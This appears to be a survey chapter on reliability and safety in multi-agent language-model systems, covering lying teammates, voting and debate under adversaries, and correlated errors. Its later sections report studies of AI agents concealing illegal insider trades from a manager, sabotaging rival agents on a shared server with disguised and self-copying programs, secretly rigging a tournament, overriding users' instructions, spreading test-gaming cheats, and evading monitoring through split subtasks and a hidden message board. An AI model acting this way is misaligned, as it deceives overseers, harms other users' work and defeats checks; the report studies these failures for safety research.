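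Anthropic compared the models with two policies: "trust everyone", which averages all reports, and "learn who lies", which drops a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 0.62, while Mythos 5, the best model tested, stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally closed more of the gap from "trust everyone" to "learn who lies".

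The scripted liar did not adapt, which made it an easy opponent in that respect. A scout that had studied the listener could limit its lies to routes that no other scout could see.

### When the lone dissenter is right

A second experiment by Anthropic posed the opposite problem. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while the facts that revealed the better one were each known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

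Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would do so 31% of the time, since a tie is not a majority, so the weaker groups did little better than chance or worse. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, which means the groups went wrong by failing to share or use the facts in discussion. As happens in human groups, some agents never mentioned what only they knew, and others didn't press the point once a consensus had formed.

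*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found similar pressure from the majority in logic problems. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Against an incorrect majority, some models did much worse than others. Agents rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but when they did, it improved final accuracy more than any other kind of revision.

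Making agents uniformly more sceptical or more trusting cannot reduce both errors, believing a lying dissenter and rejecting a correct one. Suppose an agent sides with a lone dissenter with probability $t$. It is right with probability $t$ when the dissenter is right, and with probability $1-t$ when the dissenter is lying. If the two cases are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever the value of $t$.

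To do better, the agent needs evidence that distinguishes a lie from a fact that only one peer knows. The lying scout contradicted others who had seen the same route. In the hidden-fact task, nobody contradicted the decisive fact because nobody else knew it. An agent could therefore check whether its peers could have known a fact before treating their silence as disagreement. Subset voting, described earlier for teams with learned messages, does not make this distinction.

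The agent can also judge a report by its sender's track record. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each team member a score and gradually penalises those that behave adversarially. This works against members that lie repeatedly, but a new member that reports a decisive fact has no track record to support its claim.

### A stag hunt with reversed choices

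False reports can also undermine cooperation when agents need to know what the others will do. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested this with a group version of the stag hunt. In the main setting, five agents running the same model each choose stag or hare, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose stag. Choosing stag earns an agent 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while choosing hare always earns 2.

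Stag is therefore worth choosing if the hunt succeeds at least half the time. Suppose an agent believes that each of the other four will choose stag with probability $q$, independently. If it chooses stag too, the hunt succeeds when at least two of the others join:

$$S(q) = 1 - (1-q)^4 - 4q(1-q)^3.$$

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that none or exactly one of the four chooses stag. Setting $S(q) = 1/2$ gives $q \approx 0.39$. Cooperation needs little trust here because the hunt can succeed even if two of the others don't choose stag. If all five had to choose stag, the condition would be $q^4 \ge 1/2$, and $q$ would have to be at least 0.84.

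The five agents choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices with a one-sentence justification for each. Between one and four of the agents are "corrupted". After a corrupted agent chooses, a program reverses its choice in the public record, and the same model writes a justification for the reversed choice. The reversed choice also counts in the game. The agents don't know which of them are corrupted.

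| Corrupted agents | Success by original choices | Success by executed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most groups still originally chose stag often enough to succeed, but the program turned their successes into failures. The executed results alone would make it look as if the agents had stopped cooperating. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three or four choices, too few stag hunters remain, whatever the agents believe about each other. With four corrupted agents, the hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four originally chose hare.

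The agents did respond to what they read. A simple rule matched 83% of honest agents' choices: choose stag if it makes up at least 39% of the choices reported so far in the round (the threshold differs for other group sizes). Yet when four of the five agents were corrupted, honest agents earned an average of 1.44 per turn, less than the 2 they could have earned by always choosing hare.

Liu and colleagues ran no five-agent games without corruption, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 97% to 78% the corruption caused. The success rate calculated from the agents' original choices cannot serve as a baseline, because agents that chose later had already seen reversed choices.

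The experiment also changes both the action that counts and the public record of it. The record is therefore correct about what each agent did and wrong only about what it had chosen, which makes the reversal closer to implementation noise than to a lie. Isolating the effect of false reports would require reversing the record but executing the original choices, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

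### A member that promises stag and hunts hare

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) includes the missing baseline. It uses a four-player stag hunt in which each player broadcasts one word and then chooses an action, so what players say can differ from what they do. If all four choose stag, each earns 10. Otherwise, stag earns 0. Hare always earns 3. The liar always broadcasts "stag". The table shows how often the other players chose stag, in 20 games of five rounds per condition.

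| Liar | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 85% | 89% |
| Always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 38% | 50% |
| Hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% | 61% |

The hunt cannot succeed when one member always hunts hare, so the other agents' reactions are the informative result. Their reasoning showed that they noticed the betrayal after one round, but many kept choosing stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents typically switched to hare permanently and earned 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama agents typically kept hunting stag and earned 0.45.

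The three honest models should have stopped cooperating with this liar sooner, but they could have done better by continuing to cooperate with the one that hunted hare only half the time. If all three had kept choosing stag, each would have averaged 5 per round, compared with 3 from hare. Instead, their cooperation fell by half, and they earned 2.37.

A model's reaction could also depend on group size. GPT-4o switched to hare for good in all 27 of its games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. Most of the models in this study are also well behind current ones, so the difference between kinds of betrayal is more likely to last than the ranking of models.

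Telling agents that they were missing messages did more harm than the missing messages themselves. When each agent saw messages from only two neighbours and was told so, all four chose stag in 5% of rounds, even without a liar. When El Mir and colleagues restricted the messages without telling the agents, all four chose stag in every round. They suspect the notice made agents treat the unseen player's intentions as a risk. However, the prompt without the notice also left out the number of players, which might explain part of the difference.

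### Team structure and spare paths for evidence

In most deployed teams, the agents divide up a task, and one member's mistake can spoil the others' work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty member into each of six systems that wrote code, solved maths problems, and translated and judged texts. They either instructed the faulty member to make subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

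Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a senior agent sees several colleagues' answers to the same problem. Two remedies, telling agents to challenge what they receive and adding an inspector to correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the loss in the more vulnerable teams. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

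A newer study seems to contradict the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams more than 29,000 times while messages were lost, delayed or incomplete. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the step where an agent passed its evidence to the agent that would check it or decide. When that message was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. For faults at earlier stages, the difference was less than one point. In a flat team, the deciding agent could often get the same evidence by another route. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, the senior agent had several answers to compare. Both results therefore favour giving the deciding agent a second source,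 whether the team is flat or hierarchical.

Zhou and colleagues found that a second source of evidence helped more than a different model. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5%. Overall, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% for incomplete messages, which can still read normally when a line is missing. Recovering the evidence from elsewhere worked only if the same fault had not affected every route.

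### What voting, debate and learned routing achieve

A Byzantine agent is a team member that may report anything, through fault or malice. A classical result in computer science is that a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents solving school maths problems kept their consensus even when six of seven members (85.7%) were malicious. The two results are compatible because the classical limit is for guarantees that hold against any attack, even when nobody can check the content of messages, whereas an agent that can solve the problem itself doesn't need to trust the majority.

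Agents that cannot check an answer can vote on it. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 84% of the time. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, the majority's accuracy falls to 65%, below the 70% of a single honest agent. If two do, it falls to 34%.

Weighting votes by the confidence agents report would help only if they reported it honestly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that an earlier method relied on self-reported confidence, so a malicious agent could claim to be certain. In the paper's own method, the recipient estimates how much confidence a message deserves.

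Debate alone may add little to a vote, even though it lets agents explain and revise their answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent as updating its beliefs according to how many peers give each answer. In this model, the agents' average accuracy is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value. Agents switch to both correct and incorrect answers, and on average the effects cancel. Debate can help if agents judge arguments as well as count answers, but then a dishonest agent can also mislead them with a persuasive argument.

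Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. Three agents debated hard maths problems over five rounds. The agents were three Llama models, or two Llamas and a different model that was either honest or instructed to argue for a plausible wrong answer. A revision counts as harmful if an agent changes its answer to a wrong one.

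| Third member | Share of first revisions that were harmful | Final accuracy of honest members |
|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Different model, honest | 35% | 71% |
| Different model, adversarial | 90% | 22% |

Harmful revisions rose from 11% of all answers in the all-Llama panel to about 40% in the panel with the adversary. This was mainly because the panel with the adversary changed its answers more often, in 44% of cases compared with 12%. The share of revisions that were harmful rose only from 89% to 90%.

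The choice of measure also affects the advice. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely the new member must be to turn out adversarial before adding it does more harm than good. Using the harmful share, this break-even probability is 98%. Using the final accuracies in the table, it is 59%, because

$$\frac{71-42}{71-22} \approx 0.59.$$

The honest member's benefit may also come partly from being better at mathematics than the other members, rather than from being different from them. The 71% also appears to include the honest member's own answers.

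Adding a different honest model also protected a panel that already had an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues took the problems that all honest members initially got right and measured how often at least one member later abandoned the right answer. This happened on 14% of those problems in the all-Llama panel with no adversary and on 31% when one Llama was adversarial. The figure fell to 6% when they kept the adversary but replaced one of the honest Llamas with an honest model of another kind.

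A team can also learn who should talk to whom. In *Agent Q-Mix*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) left the language models unchanged and trained a small network to choose how each agent communicates in each round, for example whether it works alone, asks one colleague or broadcasts to everyone. The training reward rises with accuracy and falls with the amount of text used.

When one of three agents was an adversary, the accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' network on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by 2.86 percentage points, compared with 8.57 for debate and 10.00 for the AutoGen framework. The test had only 70 questions, so these drops amount to two, six and seven questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the network learned to route messages around an unreliable agent. The result is consistent with this, but a difference of four or five questions is weak evidence.

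### Teams that deceive their manager

These defences compare team members with one another, so they cannot help when the whole team agrees on a false account. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a simulated investment firm. An insider tells the agents about a coming merger, and it would be illegal to trade on the tip. The agents decide whether to trade and report their reasons to a manager, who then asks directly whether they knew about the merger in advance. Either one agent does everything, or three divide the work, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy, and one trading and writing the report. The agents are not told to use the tip or to hide it.

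| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Trades on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Conceals this in the report, having traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Keeps concealing it when asked, having concealed it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Does all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Persistent deception was twice as common in teams as among single agents, mainly because teams traded on the tip more often. If teams had concealed the trade and persisted in the deception at the single agents' rates, their rate of persistent deception would still have been 59.8%. Agents that made the illegal trade nearly always lied about it, whether they worked alone or in teams.

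Teams were especially prone to deception when the firm's survival was at stake. They deceived persistently in 87% of these runs, compared with 36% for single agents. The gap was widest when the instructions stressed ethical conduct, which restrained single agents much more than teams. Onyame and colleagues found shared cover stories and coordinated justifications in the teams' messages. Teams also write more than single agents before deciding, so the extra deliberation might contribute to the difference, along with the presence of colleagues.

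Honesty training reduced persistent deception in teams, even though none of its examples involved insider trading. Fine-tuning on general examples of honest answers lowered the rate from 62% to 30%. It fell to 15% when a small honest model then guided the word choices of each larger model during further training. Another language model judged which reports were deceptive. All seven models tested were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the rates may be different for the strongest current models.

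### Whether a prompted model is a learner

In game theory, a learner is a rule that turns the history of play into the next action, usually with some guarantee about the results. A language model with fixed weights can still count as a learner. Fictitious play is also a fixed rule, and only its record of the opponent's past actions changes. A language model's record is the text in its context, and the agents that stopped hunting stag after a betrayal had clearly adapted to that record.

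Prompting a model does not guarantee no-regret learning. In the game with a liar that always hunted hare, the best fixed action was hare, which earns 3 per round. An agent that trusted the liar once and then switched to hare would average 2.4 per round over five rounds. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned close to this, so their regret was roughly the loss from trusting the liar once. Qwen and Llama had a regret of about 2.55 per round and showed little sign of reducing it. Five rounds are too few to show whether any of these models would be a no-regret learner in the long run.

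A model's behaviour can also depend on features of the text that a learning algorithm would never receive as input. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and presented the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 6.2 percentage points. The differences in the three other models were not statistically significant, although one was 13.8 points.

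The wording used to describe the agent's character had a much larger effect. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description of their strategic character and 23.0% with a more elaborate version. Against fixed opponents, the same rewording changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Two copies respond to each other's changed behaviour, which can amplify a small difference, although interaction reduced the effect in one of the four models. A designer who tests an agent against fixed opponents may therefore underestimate how sensitive it is to wording.

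Designers also choose what the history contains. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies whether agents see only their own past actions or also those of others, and whether they see payoffs or regret. Many learning algorithms are built to reduce regret, so when the prompt includes an agent's regret, the software around the model has already carried out part of the learning rule.

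A population of agents can also adapt while each agent stays the same. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations of 12 agents in which successful types multiplied. Starting from equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, populations using Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies became entirely aggressive in 2% of runs. This rose to 24% of runs when 10% of actions flipped by accident.

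Selection can favour cooperation over aggression. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six models always defected in one-round dilemmas. Repeated play increased cooperation, but much less when partners varied. Binding contracts and trusted mediators increased it most, and with such arrangements in place, cooperation became more common when models that earned more gained a larger share of the population. An operator who replaces poorly performing models selects among them in a similar way, even if no model learns from its own games.

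An agent that adapts in context also loses what it has learned when the context ends. Each of El Mir and colleagues' games began with an empty history, so a liar could exploit the same model's trust in the first round of every game. Because the weights are fixed, an attacker can also practise in private against a copy, as the Go adversaries did against a frozen KataGo. An operator can store notes or credibility scores and supply them in the next session so that the agent can recognise past liars, but an attacker can build up a good record before lying or return under a new name.

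## Language-model agents with conflicting tasks on one server

Language-model agents can conflict even if none starts out faulty or dishonest, because their users may want incompatible things. In August 2026, Anthropic put three copies of a model in this position after noticing similar behaviour in real deployments.

Each copy had its own virtual machine and had to rewrite an application's Python backend in another programming language. The backend ran on a fourth machine, which all three agents could change. But each agent had a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and observed the agents for four hours per run.

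### From interference to sabotage

An agent that installed its own version interfered with the other two. At first this was a side effect of following instructions, but agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were interfering on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the other agents' work. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and some disabled the other agents' accounts. The sabotage became more aggressive over time, and some of the malicious programs could copy themselves.

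The agents also used disguise. One Opus 4.6 agent, which had not been told to deceive anyone, planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. Other agents installed malicious code that looked like a rival's work. In a conflict among three agents, this can lead one to retaliate against the wrong rival.

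### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

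In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left messages in the shared code apologising for the sabotage and explaining the conflict, then removed their malicious programs and asked a human to intervene. The two oldest models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and Anthropic suspects this is why they kept escalating.

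In some runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent first locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Mythos 5 was thus more resilient than robust. A more capable model can also take forceful action faster, which matters if the damage is hard to undo.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict themselves with a tournament. They compared the application's performance in each language, and the losers gave up their tasks. In one case, the Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but on which Rust would probably win, and its reasoning included a warning not to let the others notice. Tournaments stopped the fighting, but the agents set aside their users' instructions without asking. When agents instead call a truce and refer the question to a human, the decision stays with the people who gave the instructions.

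It is unclear how far these results would carry over to other settings. A LessWrong post about Anthropic's findings raised the question of whether the cooperation emerged by itself or the company deliberately trained for it. The three agents were also copies of one model, so when one proposed a truce, the others were likely to agree. A Mythos 5 agent might do worse with a model that keeps fighting.

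### Where the comparison with a repeated game fails

The escalation resembles retaliation between tit-for-tat players after a slip, since each harmful act provokes another. But forgiveness alone would not have resolved this conflict. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can return to mutual cooperation, which is a good outcome for both, whereas the backend could end up in only one language, so at least two agents had to give up what their users had asked for.

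The players in a repeated game also know that they have an opponent and can see what it did. An agent whose program keeps stopping has to work out whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or a colleague. It can also respond in far more than two ways, such as restarting its program, undoing a rival's work, imitating the rival, writing to it or asking for help. No fixed scale shows which response is proportionate.

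The agents also had no agreed payoffs. Their users had asked for a particular language without saying how much it mattered compared with a working backend, so the agents had to judge for themselves what counted as success. An agent that counts only its own migration has little reason to stop fighting, but a truce becomes the better outcome if it infers that its user would not want it to sabotage colleagues.

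The power to remove an opponent changes the incentives most. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-0.9} = 30.$$

Defecting once and suffering permanent punishment afterwards is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$, which is less than continued cooperation is worth. But if a player can defect, lock its opponent out in the same round, and earn 4 per round alone from then on, defecting is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 40 = 41$. The threat of retaliation no longer deters defection, because a locked-out opponent can't retaliate, and each player has a reason to act first. Operators can remove this option by denying agents control over one another's accounts.

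### Conflicts over shared resources

Agents can escalate a conflict without hacking anything. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two agents. The first keeps products in stock, and the second limits the money tied up in inventory. When the first orders more, the second delays those orders. The first then marks every order as critical. The second responds by requiring approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents may meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts.

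*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) compared one agent serving several simulated users with a team in which each user had an agent. The agents did everyday tasks that required sharing something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. The teams did worse in all four environments. Depending on the model and the task, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

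No single remedy worked in every setting. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

Agents can also avoid conflict by working on different files. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but abandoned many that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a lot of code and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, so better coordination did not make up for the models' other weaknesses.

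### When agents make the same choice

The agents in the migration experiment all misread the situation in the same way. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, as the pricing agents described earlier did. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code.

The same tendency that causes harmless name clashes can also overload a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. To get their jobs accepted, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Ten such programs would send that many requests in a little over two hours. It is reasonable for one agent to try again when its job isn't accepted, but the system is overloaded when all of them do so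 constantly.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Most of the noise models described earlier treat errors as independent, so they would underestimate how often defections like these coincide.

#### Majority votes with shared errors

Correlated errors also weaken the usual safeguard of asking several agents and taking a majority vote. Suppose each checker wrongly approves a bad piece of code 10% of the time. With three independent checkers, the majority is wrong if exactly two or all three are wrong:

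$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

The table compares this with checkers that always make the same mistake.

| Checkers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10% |

With identical errors, the extra checkers add nothing except false reassurance, because they agree unanimously even when they are wrong.

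Real models fall between these extremes. Suppose each of $k$ voters is right with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two voters' correctness. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big).$$

Independent voters have a variance of $p(1-p)/k$. The group is therefore as variable as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

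$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

However many voters join, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions it beat the panel.

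Part of the correlation may come from ambiguous questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. Models that share a defensible minority reading would count as making the same mistake. Grouping questions by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups, but this grouping may not capture every ambiguity.

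*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote could not distinguish this agreement from agreement on the right answer.

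Choosing models from different developers should help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors. But it also found more similar errors among more accurate models, so the best models may be poor at catching one another's errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On the benchmark with the largest improvement, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions unanswered. That is still useful if a human can deal with the unanswered questions.

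### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also become more alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid reported 17 experiments on whether programming agents copy a teammate's cheating. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

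Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check marked each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teams produced these records themselves, so some of the gap may arise because certain problems tempted many agents to cheat. Vaid also tested agents with planted records, in which one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

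The starting rate of 44% was high because the agents knew that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In another experiment, where agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents given this information cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. But agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, and they often copied cheats labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

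An honest agent's warning worked better when the cheat did not have official approval. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. Adding a note to the record that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because Vaid did not randomly assign which neighbours cheated.

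The habit of cheating persisted mainly within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Not every model copied its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid's experiments also covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat.

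#### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Constantin (2026), in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a cheat arose that the researchers had not planted. They wanted to study how a large group collaborates, so they asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could message each other, and every proof that passed an automatic grader went into a shared library. The researchers forbade cheating and warned that any cheater would receive zero credit.

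After 57 minutes, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then noticed that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a conjecture. This made the conjecture trivially true without changing its text, much as one could "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5 by redefining the plus sign. The false proof passed and entered the library, where other agents could copy its method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

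Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises how the agents behaved:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit readily | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 14 (37%) used it. Some that hesitated saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because cheaters kept claiming problems first, and solved problems left the pool.

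The objectors filed bug reports, posted public warnings and proposed fixes, and one stopped working in protest. But nobody was reading the feedback channel during the run, and the agents had no way to challenge a proof or remove it from the library. The grader had also approved the false proofs before the objectors warned about them, and Vaid found warnings least effective in that situation. This was a single run without a comparison group, so it shows that cheating can spread this way but not how often it does.

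The defences against lying informants would not have stopped either kind of cheating. The record in Vaid's experiments was accurate, since the code had passed the visible tests, and anyone could inspect the false proofs in DeepMind's library. Both systems were vulnerable because one automatic check decided what the whole group saw as acceptable. Vaid therefore recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

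### Safety properties that fail in groups

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that many safety properties of individual agents don't carry over to groups. A group may resist correction even if each member accepts it, and may be capable of harm that no member could do alone.

In the clearest of Anderson's examples, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign. A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss such a plan even if it judges every subtask sensibly.

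Low failure rates don't carry over either. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding and using an exploit, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

If all 100 agents make identical choices, the chance that any of them uses the exploit is only 1%, but then they all use it at once. Copying combines the drawbacks of both cases, because an exploit that only one agent would have found can spread to the rest.

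Anderson also discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They set up a hidden message board and used exploits that other agents had found. In its reasoning, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. This suggests that the group made its members behave worse, but Anderson lists several reasons for caution. OpenAI had disabled some monitoring and used models with weakened refusals. The agents were also unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the others' example may have encouraged only agents already inclined to cheat. Many details remained unclear when Anderson wrote.

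The general evidence on how strongly bad behaviour spreads is also mixed. Anderson cites a study that found the risk from self-propagating ideas among agents easy to reduce at present, but adds that the ideas that would spread in a real group may be hard to simulate.

Tests of single agents cannot settle these questions, so developers also need to test groups. Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they check, ideally from different families, so that both are less likely to fail together. Training is harder to get right because developers want agents to stick to their assigned task when their peers are cheating, but agents that stick to it too firmly may fight over a shared server, as Anthropic's did.
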